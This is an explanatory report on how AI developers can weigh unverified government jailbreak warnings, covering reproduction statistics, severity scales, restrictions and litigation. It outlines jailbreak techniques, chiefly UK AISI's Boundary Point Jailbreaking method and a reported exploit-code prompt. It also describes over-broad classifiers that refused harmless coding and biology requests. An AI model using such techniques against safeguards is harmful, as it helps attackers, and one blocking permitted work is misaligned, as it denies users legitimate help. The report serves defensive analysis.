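Suppose the engineers make n attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had the same chance p of working, the chance of n failures would be (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. Thirty failed attempts give an upper bound of about 10 percent, and 300 give about 1 percent.

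A 1 percent success rate is still useful to an attacker, who can try again. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards at a similar 1.4 percent per attempt. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a three in four chance of at least one success.

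Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks Amazon's specific technique in over 99 percent of cases, but didn't say how many trials it ran. To claim a rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, it would have needed about 300 trials without a miss, or about 475 with one miss.

These bounds assume independent attempts, which engineers rarely make. Suppose they write ten templates and run each one thirty times. If each template always works or always fails, the repeats add almost no information, and the engineers have in effect made ten attempts. The upper bound on the share of templates that would work is then about 26 percent, not the 1 percent they would get by treating all 300 runs as independent. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which here means saying whether they counted runs or templates.

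More important, the bound covers only the kind of attempt the engineers made, not techniques that nobody tried. For example, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 66,000 for attempts of that kind.

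A month later UK AISI published a new method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. When a model refuses every harmful prompt, an attacker can't tell which attempts nearly succeeded. UK AISI's researchers therefore added random distortions to the text of many harmful prompts so that some versions got through, and used the share that did as a score. They then adjusted the attack text to keep the score high while they gradually removed the distortions. Once the distortions were gone, the attack worked on the whole batch of prompts and often on others too.

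The testers had presumably not used this method, so the figure of 1 in 66,000 did not measure how well Anthropic's defences would work against it. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting.

When a developer has only a verbal warning, the main weakness of a failed reproduction is that the official's source may have used a technique the engineers didn't think of.

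### How much the missing prompt is worth: an invented example

A developer can use Bayes' rule to combine a warning with the result of a test. Every number in this example is invented. A flaw is "severe" here if it gives attackers abilities that no available tool provides.

Before any warning, the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has a severe flaw. An official then gives an oral warning. The developer judges that such a warning would come with probability 0.9 if the flaw were severe, and with probability 0.2 if it weren't, because officials also pass on minor findings. The probability of a severe flaw rises to

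0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 19 percent.

The engineers try to reproduce the flaw from the description and fail. If the flaw is severe, they had a 40 percent chance of failing, because a description leaves out so much. If it isn't, they had a 95 percent chance of failing, and the other 5 percent allows for mistaking a harmless output for a severe one. Their failure lowers the probability that the flaw is severe from 19 percent to 9 percent, which is still almost twice the developer's estimate before the warning.

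Suppose the official had handed over the exact prompt instead. If the flaw were severe, the engineers would have only a 0.02 chance of failing to see it, so the same failure would lower the probability from 19 percent to 0.5 percent.

The prompt is worth even more when the two sides start far apart. Imagine an official who has followed the model's progress with alarm and begins at 30 percent, but agrees with the developer on all the other numbers:

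| Stage | Developer | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 5% | 30% |
| After the oral warning | 19% | 66% |
| If reproduction from the description then fails | 9% | 45% |
| If reproduction with the exact prompt fails instead | 0.5% | 4% |

If a developer tests a model using only an official's description of a flaw and can't reproduce it, the developer can reasonably think the flaw probably isn't severe, while the official can reasonably think the chance that it's severe is close to even. Each may suspect the other of bad faith. If the developer tests with the exact prompt and can't reproduce the flaw, both will think a severe flaw is unlikely. An official who withholds the prompt therefore makes it harder for the developer to convince him that the model is safe.

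The result in this example depends heavily on how freely officials warn. If they would have passed on a minor finding with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the developer's estimate would have risen from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. A developer should therefore keep a record of past warnings and how they turned out.

### The draft severity scale

A developer that reproduces a jailbreak still has to decide how serious it is. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for this called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

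An assessor rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The top score for capability gain requires output that would speed up even an expert. Breadth counts how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponization covers how much effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability covers how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

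If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example for each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

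Similarly, in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating for the same model output falls from serious in 2021 to zero today because attackers' other tools have improved.

An assessor can raise the final level above the one set by the total, but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix.

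Anthropic hasn't published a score for Amazon's finding. The public accounts support two quite different ones:

| Axis | Mild reading | Harsh reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same outputs | Above zero, because exploit code helps a novice who has only a scanner |
| Breadth | Low, with one exploit for one known flaw | Higher, because the technique also found flaws in batches of code |
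| Ease of weaponization | Low, given the multistep manual process that Moussouris described | High, if the prompt was literally "fix this code", as Techzine relays |
| Discoverability | Zero while Amazon kept the technique confidential | High once newspapers had printed the gist |

On the mild reading, only the first row, capability gain, counts. The gain is zero, so the finding rates CJS-0, which is correct if Anthropic's comparison is sound. On the harsh reading, the finding earns perhaps one point for capability gain, and its scores on the other axes then count too. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the rating by more than one level.

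The disagreement is about the baseline, the tools the assessor assumes an attacker already has. Anthropic includes other widely available AI models, so it finds zero gain. An assessor who counted only scanners and public exploit tools might find some gain, since a custom script can save a novice some work. An official might instead compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with Fable 5 as Anthropic meant it to behave. By that measure, almost any bypass is a gain. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it classed what Amazon obtained, including exploit code, as routine defensive work.

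Anthropic's baseline is the best of the three for judging danger, because an attacker can use the other models. But the baseline rises whenever any company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, so every other company's jailbreaks score lower even though attackers have become more capable overall. A low score means that restricting this one model would achieve little, not that the ability is harmless. A year before the Fable 5 dispute, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

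The scale also doesn't deal well with the officials' worry about what a technique might unlock next, because the assessor scores outputs that someone has already obtained. The assessor's power to raise the final level might cover this worry, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether the assessor may use it once a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

Anthropic already applies the draft to jailbreaks that researchers submit through its HackerOne programme, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. No government agency appears to have adopted it.

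In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it with Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework has four components that closely match the draft's, each scored from zero to three, and a baseline that moves as models improve. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that one scale grew out of the other.

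In June, CNAS proposed different axes, including depth, which is not among Anthropic's four. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, for a long conversation, or for an agent that carries out a long task by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. If officials had done this before the June order, they would have had their own assessment of capability gain.

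### When the claim is about an adversary

Most of this procedure fails when the official claims that a foreign group has used the model, stolen it or plans to use it. The engineers then have no behaviour to reproduce and can only search their records.

Usage records can show what an account asked, what the model returned and when, but not who was using the account. Another company may also hold some of the useful details. For instance, customers can reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the cloud provider, rather than the developer, may know who is paying.

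A 30-day retention rule, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, covers a larger share of a model's use when the model is new. When the export controls arrived on 12 June, the public had been using Fable 5 for three days, so the records should have covered all of that use. Without a deliberate copy, the last of those records could have expired by 12 July. For a model that has been on sale for six months, 30 days of records cover about a sixth of that time. A developer should therefore preserve its records on the day a warning arrives, before deciding whether to believe the official.

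Extending the earlier example, again with invented numbers, shows how little an empty search proves. Suppose the 19 percent is this time the probability that a foreign group has misused the model. If it has, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it used the developer's own service rather than a stolen copy, a 50 percent chance that the retained records cover some of that use, and a 50 percent chance that investigators recognise it if they do. Multiplying these gives the search a 20 percent chance of detecting any misuse that occurred. If it finds nothing, the probability of misuse falls only from 19 percent to 16 percent.

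Accounts that match the description can also mislead the developer. Thousands of customers ask a model to review code, and some of them use foreign addresses and shared payment cards for ordinary reasons. Before the developer closes a cluster of accounts and announces that it has confirmed the claim, it should check how many unrelated accounts fit the description just as well.

Officials can make the search much stronger without naming their source. They can give a range of dates, or a list of a thousand network addresses that mixes a few real ones with decoys. If the developer still has complete records for those dates and finds no activity from any of the listed addresses, it has good evidence that the group didn't reach its service from them. The records wouldn't show whether a stolen copy of the model was running on someone else's machines.

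## Deciding what to do while the evidence is still missing

After questioning the officials and running its own tests, a developer may still be unsure whether the warning is right. It might put the probability at 9 or 19 percent, and it has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. How free it is to decide depends on whether the government has ordered it to act or only asked.

### Orders and requests

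A developer that disputes a binding order can ask a court to suspend it, but must obey it until the court does. According to Dawn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued his letter of 12 June as an order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic thought he was mistaken but still switched off both models that night.

Unlike an order, a request leaves the developer a choice, but the two can be hard to tell apart when a cabinet secretary is on the phone. The developer should ask which law the official is relying on, what will happen if it declines, and whether the official will put the answers in writing. If the official names no law, the developer can reply in writing that it is treating the message as a request, and state what it agrees to do and for how long. On 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic for hours before the letter arrived. Unless they had already sent something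 binding that neither side has mentioned, Anthropic was free to refuse until then, though refusing risked the order that followed.

Even an order may leave some decisions to the company. Anthropic cut off all users in June because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign nationals. A developer that already had this information about its business customers' staff might have kept part of the service running. The reported terms of Lutnick's letter didn't require a full shutdown, though he may have wanted one.

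Congress may give officials more power to issue orders. In September 2026, senators were debating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court. The bill had not advanced by late October, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

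The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, in the same month that Anthropic received its order. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. According to The Decoder, which cites a report in The Information, the push for a phased release came from talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI told senior officials its plan for a limited release. Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. They discussed the model on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

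Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The restriction covered the flagship version, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the list to be so short. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Anews' *OpenAI launches limited release of new model in US only* (2026) notes that the partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas employees could use the models too. By contrast,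 the order against Anthropic had barred even foreign staff working inside the country.

Roytburg and Nolan attribute the request to general worry about advanced cyber capabilities and mention no particular jailbreak, so OpenAI had no specific claim to test. It did have results from its own tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top cyber risk level in its safety policy, but conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

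OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it agreed because a short preview offered the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It didn't say that officials had persuaded it of any danger.

The preview lasted thirteen days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman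 said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

Some critics doubt that OpenAI had a real choice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in October. These doubts are reasonable, because Lutnick's department had forced a rival's models off the market two weeks before he called Altman, and Altman almost certainly had that in mind.

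But OpenAI did better than a company under an order. It could say publicly when it hoped to finish, its partners' foreign staff kept their access, and it was not left with a suspended licence requirement that Commerce could bring back.

A developer should also check whether a request would make the evidence harder to obtain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to the Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A company that agrees temporarily loses access to some of the few outsiders who could check a US agency's claim about its model.

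### The options

When the developer has a choice, it has roughly four options, which it can also combine.

| Option | Must the developer know the behaviour? | Main cost | How easily it can reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with closer monitoring | No, though it helps | Any real harm continues until someone notices it | At once, but it can't take back what attackers have already obtained |
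| Block the reported behaviour | Yes | Refused harmless requests | Quickly if the block is narrow; loosening a broad one can take weeks |
| Limit access to known users | No | Everyone off the list loses the model, including many defenders | In stages, by adding customers |
| Suspend the model | No | Every user loses it | Technically at once, but some customers may not come back |

Closer monitoring includes reviewing an account's conversations together, as OpenAI's systems can. A month of questions may distinguish an attacker from a defender, even though a single question about a software flaw looks much the same from either. Monitoring is well suited to a warning about an adversary, because the developer may learn who is involved and can then close those accounts. CNA reports that Anthropic, in an October letter to California's governor, opposed requirements for "kill switches" that shut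 down whole models, preferring to disable one agent or cut off one customer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position, and the approach works only if the company can tell which customer to cut off.

Limiting access disrupts customers least before a release. OpenAI's customers had to wait for GPT-5.6, but they didn't lose a model they already relied on. Anthropic's customers had been using Fable 5 for three days when it became unavailable. Restricting access to known users gives little protection if officials suspect one of them, as they did the South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos.

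Suspension is the only option that stops all use of the model through the developer's service, whatever the flaw turns out to be, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen copy. A developer that suspends a model voluntarily should announce an end date when it does so, because restoring a model that nobody has officially cleared takes more courage than leaving it off.

### How missing detail changes the best choice: an invented example

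The numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary. If the flaw is severe, attackers do 100 units of harm a week while the model runs without restriction. Suspending the model prevents all of that harm but causes a loss of 20 units a week, because people can't use it. A targeted block causes a loss of 3 units a week, because it refuses some harmless requests. The probability that the flaw is severe is p.

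Suppose the developer knows which behaviour to block, and the block removes 80 percent of the harm. The expected weekly losses are:

- 100p for carrying on;
- 3 + 20p for the block;
- 20 for suspension.

The block is better than carrying on when p is above 3.75 percent, and better than suspension when p is below 85 percent. It is therefore the best choice between those two values, which covers nearly the whole range in which a sensible person might be unsure.

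Now suppose the official has said only that the model "helps with attacks". The engineers have to guess what to block, so the block removes only 20 percent of the harm. The block's expected loss rises to 3 + 80p. Carrying on is now best when p is below 15 percent, the block is best between 15 and about 21 percent, and suspension is best above that.

This affects disputes like the one in the earlier Bayes example. After the engineers failed to reproduce the flaw from a description, the developer put the chance of a severe flaw at 9 percent and the official put it at 45 percent.

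| Probability of a severe flaw | Carry on | Block, behaviour known | Block, behaviour unknown | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (developer) | 9 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| 45% (official) | 45 | 12 | 39 | 20 |

If both sides know what the behaviour is, both prefer the block, even though the official thinks a severe flaw is five times as likely as the developer does. If the developer doesn't know, the developer wants to carry on and the official wants the model taken down, even if both are acting in good faith.

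At 30 percent, a careful developer blocks the behaviour if it knows what the behaviour is, and otherwise suspends the model, which is the bluntest remedy available. The missing description therefore adds a loss of 11 units a week, which falls mostly on customers who have done nothing wrong. An official who withholds a prompt to protect a source should count that loss too.

Limiting access can ease this problem because it works without a description of the behaviour. Suppose it has a downside of 10 units and removes 70 percent of the harm. If the developer doesn't know the behaviour, limiting access is the best choice when the probability is between about 14 and 33 percent, and suspension is best above that. If the developer does know the behaviour, the targeted block is always better than limiting access. This may be part of why a restricted preview appeals to officials who are worried about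 a model but can't or won't name a flaw.

The example assumes that everyone counts all the losses, but attackers mostly harm people other than the developer, while the developer bears much of the cost of suspension. A developer that counted only a tenth of the harm would never suspend the model, and would use even a well-aimed block only once p reached 37.5 percent. An official who counted only a tenth of the costs to the developer and its customers would want to suspend the model if p were above 8.5 percent, even if the official knew exactly what to block. If the two sides write down their numbers, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about whose losses matter.

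The weekly figures also won't stay constant. Customers may put up with one week without a model but leave after four. Suspending a model for a few days while waiting for a promised document may therefore make sense, but the suspension can become the wrong choice if the document never comes.

### The block that Anthropic built

After reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic knew what to block and trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report. By the company's own figures, the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

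The 99 percent measures how often the classifier catches one known technique, while the 80 percent in the example is a share of all the harm, including harm from attackers who change the wording.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier behind the block also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Coding is one of the main uses of these models, so even a small increase would affect many people. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. If so, the block prevented very little harm, and its main benefit was helping to end the order. The block is worth more if officials were right that variations of the technique could expose something worse, but only to the extent that it catches those variations.

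OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6. In its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The safeguards also get in the way of harmless users, so people can easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. OpenAI describes this approach as starting conservatively and improving with experience.

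A broad block can take weeks to loosen. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon. On 7 August it announced an update that, in its own testing, cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, consulting experts, producing new training data, and retraining and checking the classifier. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model. A developer that blocks a whole subject because an official wouldn't describe the problem may need about as long to undo the block, even if it learns within days that the warning was wrong.

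Users should know when a block has affected them. Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with building advanced language models. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but users objected. The company apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Visible blocks help attackers learn which attempts failed, but hidden blocks give honest users worse answers without their knowing why, so they can't report the mistakes.

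### What to say in public

A public statement should separate what the company has seen from what officials have told it. This invented example does that:

> "On 3 March a government agency told us that users can get our model to write harmful code by presenting the request as a translation. We have not seen the prompts or outputs. We tried 400 times to reproduce the behaviour and failed, but we may not have used the same method. From today we are blocking some translation requests that involve code. We will review the block on 17 March."

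Each sentence would still be true if the agency produced an alarming prompt the next day, but "There is no evidence that our model can do this" might not be. Anthropic ran into this problem in June, when its first account of Amazon's finding left out the exploit code that Anthropic described eighteen days later. OpenAI was more careful when it wrote that Sol had not produced a full attack "under the conditions tested".

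A developer should describe its own actions and leave officials to describe theirs. OpenAI said it had received a green light for GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026), and a White House official soon denied that anyone had given permission. If OpenAI had instead said, "We are releasing the model on Thursday, after further testing by CAISI," customers would have had the information they needed and the White House would have had nothing to deny.

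The company should also leave out anything that would help an attacker repeat the technique. In the translation example, it might have to drop the word "translation" if nobody had published the method.

If someone at the company has received a classified briefing, the rules are stricter. The company should get the agency's approval before making any statement about the subject, including a denial. A press officer who doesn't know about the briefing could truthfully say she is unaware of any warning, but the company would be misleading the public by having her say it. The safer policy is always to decline to say whether agencies have given the company classified warnings. If it declines only when it has received one, journalists will soon learn that a refusal means there was a warning.

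A block can also reveal a secret if it catches only a prompt that an agency obtained covertly. The developer and the agency can agree on a wider block that covers several similar techniques, although harmless requests will then be refused more often.

### When to lift a restriction

A developer should write down what would end a restriction on the day it imposes it. Otherwise the restriction may stay because nobody wants to be the person who removed it. Any one of these could be enough:

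- officials supply the prompt, and the repaired model resists it and close variations;
- an outside tester makes an agreed number of attempts, using several different methods, and fails;
- widely available models produce the same output as easily;
- a fixed date passes and officials have offered nothing more, in which case the developer moves to a milder restriction and keeps watching.

The last condition matters most when evidence is missing, because without it an official could keep a restriction in place indefinitely by saying nothing. But it shouldn't lift the restriction automatically, since the official may have good legal reasons for staying silent.

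When the government orders a restriction, it also decides when the restriction ends, but the developer can ask for written conditions for lifting it and propose its own. Lutnick imposed the June order "until further notice", so Anthropic had to find out in meetings what would satisfy him.

Companies' published procedures don't fully cover warnings that arrive without supporting evidence. Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary protections immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but only "upon confirmation of severity". OpenAI's rapid-response process likewise begins with reproducing a reported jailbreak. A developer without the jailbreak prompt may be unable to do either, so if it followed these procedures literally, it might do nothing about a true warning. Developers need a separate rule for unconfirmed warnings, which could require them to preserve their records and increase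 monitoring the same day, and to choose a restriction within 48 hours.

### Signs of over-reaction and under-reaction

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, thought Anthropic had done too little about Fable 5, while Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, thought the government had done far too much. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

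Stamos offers a good test for over-reaction, which is whether attackers can get the same result elsewhere. If they can, restricting one model mainly hurts its honest users. Another sign of over-reaction is a block that has spread to subjects the official never mentioned. The developer should also look at who is complaining and at a random sample of blocked requests. If most of the sample comes from people repairing their own software, the block is too wide. If nobody can say what finding would end a restriction, it is probably no longer justified.

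Under-reaction is harder to see from inside a company, because the people judging the warning often built the model. They should worry if they called the jailbreak minor before trying to reproduce it, or if the warning didn't change their estimate of the danger at all. They should also worry if the fix blocks the reported wording but fails when a tester rephrases the request, or if requests resembling the official's description are becoming more common in the logs. A second warning from a source unconnected to the first should reopen the decision, even if the engineers still can't reproduce anything.

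By these tests, the published evidence fits Stamos's view of the nineteen-day shutdown better than Sacks's, at least from the point when Anthropic knew what to block. The comparison is less clear for the first night. Officials had a report that a model they considered exceptionally dangerous had produced working exploit code, and the developer's first public account didn't mention the code.

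## Contesting a decision in court when the record is secret

A developer that can't persuade officials can sue them. How closely a judge examines the evidence depends largely on which law the officials used, and the law behind the June 2026 order is one of the hardest to challenge.

### The power behind the June order

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls appear in published lists, but several sections of the regulations also let officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for something the lists don't restrict. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce sent one to Nvidia in 2022 about its most advanced AI chips. It sent others in May 2025 to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them that July during trade talks with China. The June 2026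 letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Officials don't have to explain much in these letters. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, for instance, they can demand a licence if they see an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. They can give the notice orally if they follow it with a written one within two working days. The section doesn't require them to attach evidence. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick cited controls on technology with military-intelligence uses, so he probably relied on this section or a similar one. That would also explain why he mentioned "diversion risks" when he lifted the order, since the section covers diversion to those services.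 The full letter isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm this.

If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

It is unclear whether the rule covers someone who only uses a model on the developer's servers. If a French engineer in San Francisco asks Fable 5 a question, she receives text, but the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on those servers. Commerce advised a company in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet isn't in itself an export. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill did not become law that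 year.

The government could argue that some of what a model writes, such as certain exploit code, is itself controlled technology. It could also point out that the regulations restrict "support" that Americans give to foreign military-intelligence services, and that support can be a service with no export at all. The second argument is better, but it would justify cutting off a Chinese intelligence unit more easily than cutting off the French engineer. Anthropic's foreign employees are in a different position from its customers, because some employees may handle weights or source code directly.

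Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that the June order raised legal questions about using export controls in this way. No court has answered them. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to assume that access through another program could count as a deemed export. That is sensible advice for a customer facing penalties, but it doesn't show that a judge would treat such access as a deemed export.

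### What export law leaves for a judge

A company that challenges a federal agency's decision in court normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It asks a judge to cancel the decision as arbitrary or contrary to law, and the judge compares the decision with the administrative record, the material officials used. But section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts export-control functions from most of the APA, including the sections on judicial review, public comment and formal hearings.

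A developer therefore can't ask a judge to cancel an export letter simply because Commerce had weak evidence, and it can't use the APA to make Commerce produce its file.

The developer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted this in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which concerned an earlier export law with a similar exemption. Claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce couldn't put it on an export blacklist over forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing because the company had to show an extreme error, not just a debatable reading of the law. A developer who argued that using a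 hosted model isn't an export would have to meet the same test.

Due process is the constitutional claim most relevant to missing evidence. It generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. Commerce would answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court has long held. That answer is less convincing when the government restricts service to customers inside the United States.

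A developer could also bring a free-speech claim. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *Bernstein* that export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. The law is even less settled on whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. A developer would have a simpler case if it could show that officials had restricted its product to punish the developer for something it said.

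Without suing, the developer can apply for the licence. Commerce is supposed to decide the application or send it to the president within 90 days. The developer can also appeal to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, but he is unlikely to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic went to court over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The ongoing litigation shows how judges treat a national security claim about an AI developer.

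On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude or be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, but his lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory power to do so.

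The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum dated 2 March as the government's entire rationale. Emil Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the disputed contract. Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March, each under a different statute, and Anthropic received his letters on 4 March. Anthropic already knew about the contract dispute but did not see the memorandum until after it sued on 9 March.

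The statutes differ in ways that help explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company before a decision | The statute requires none | Yes, with 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
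| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public-sector work replied in a declaration that once the Pentagon installs a model, the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to contradict him and dropped the point. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had shown it their reasons first.

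The judge held that officials had violated due process. Without a specific reason for urgency, they should have given Anthropic notice, the unclassified material and a chance to answer. She also found that they had punished the company for its public criticism, that its conduct didn't fit the statute, and that Hegseth had never properly considered milder measures. Michael had undermined the officials' case the day after the designation by emailing Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

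Anthropic would have lost part of this victory under export law, because Section 4821 would have removed its APA claims and left the constitutional ones. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. When she ruled in August, the government's appeal against her March order was on hold at both sides' request.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm because it could not later recover its losses from the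 government.

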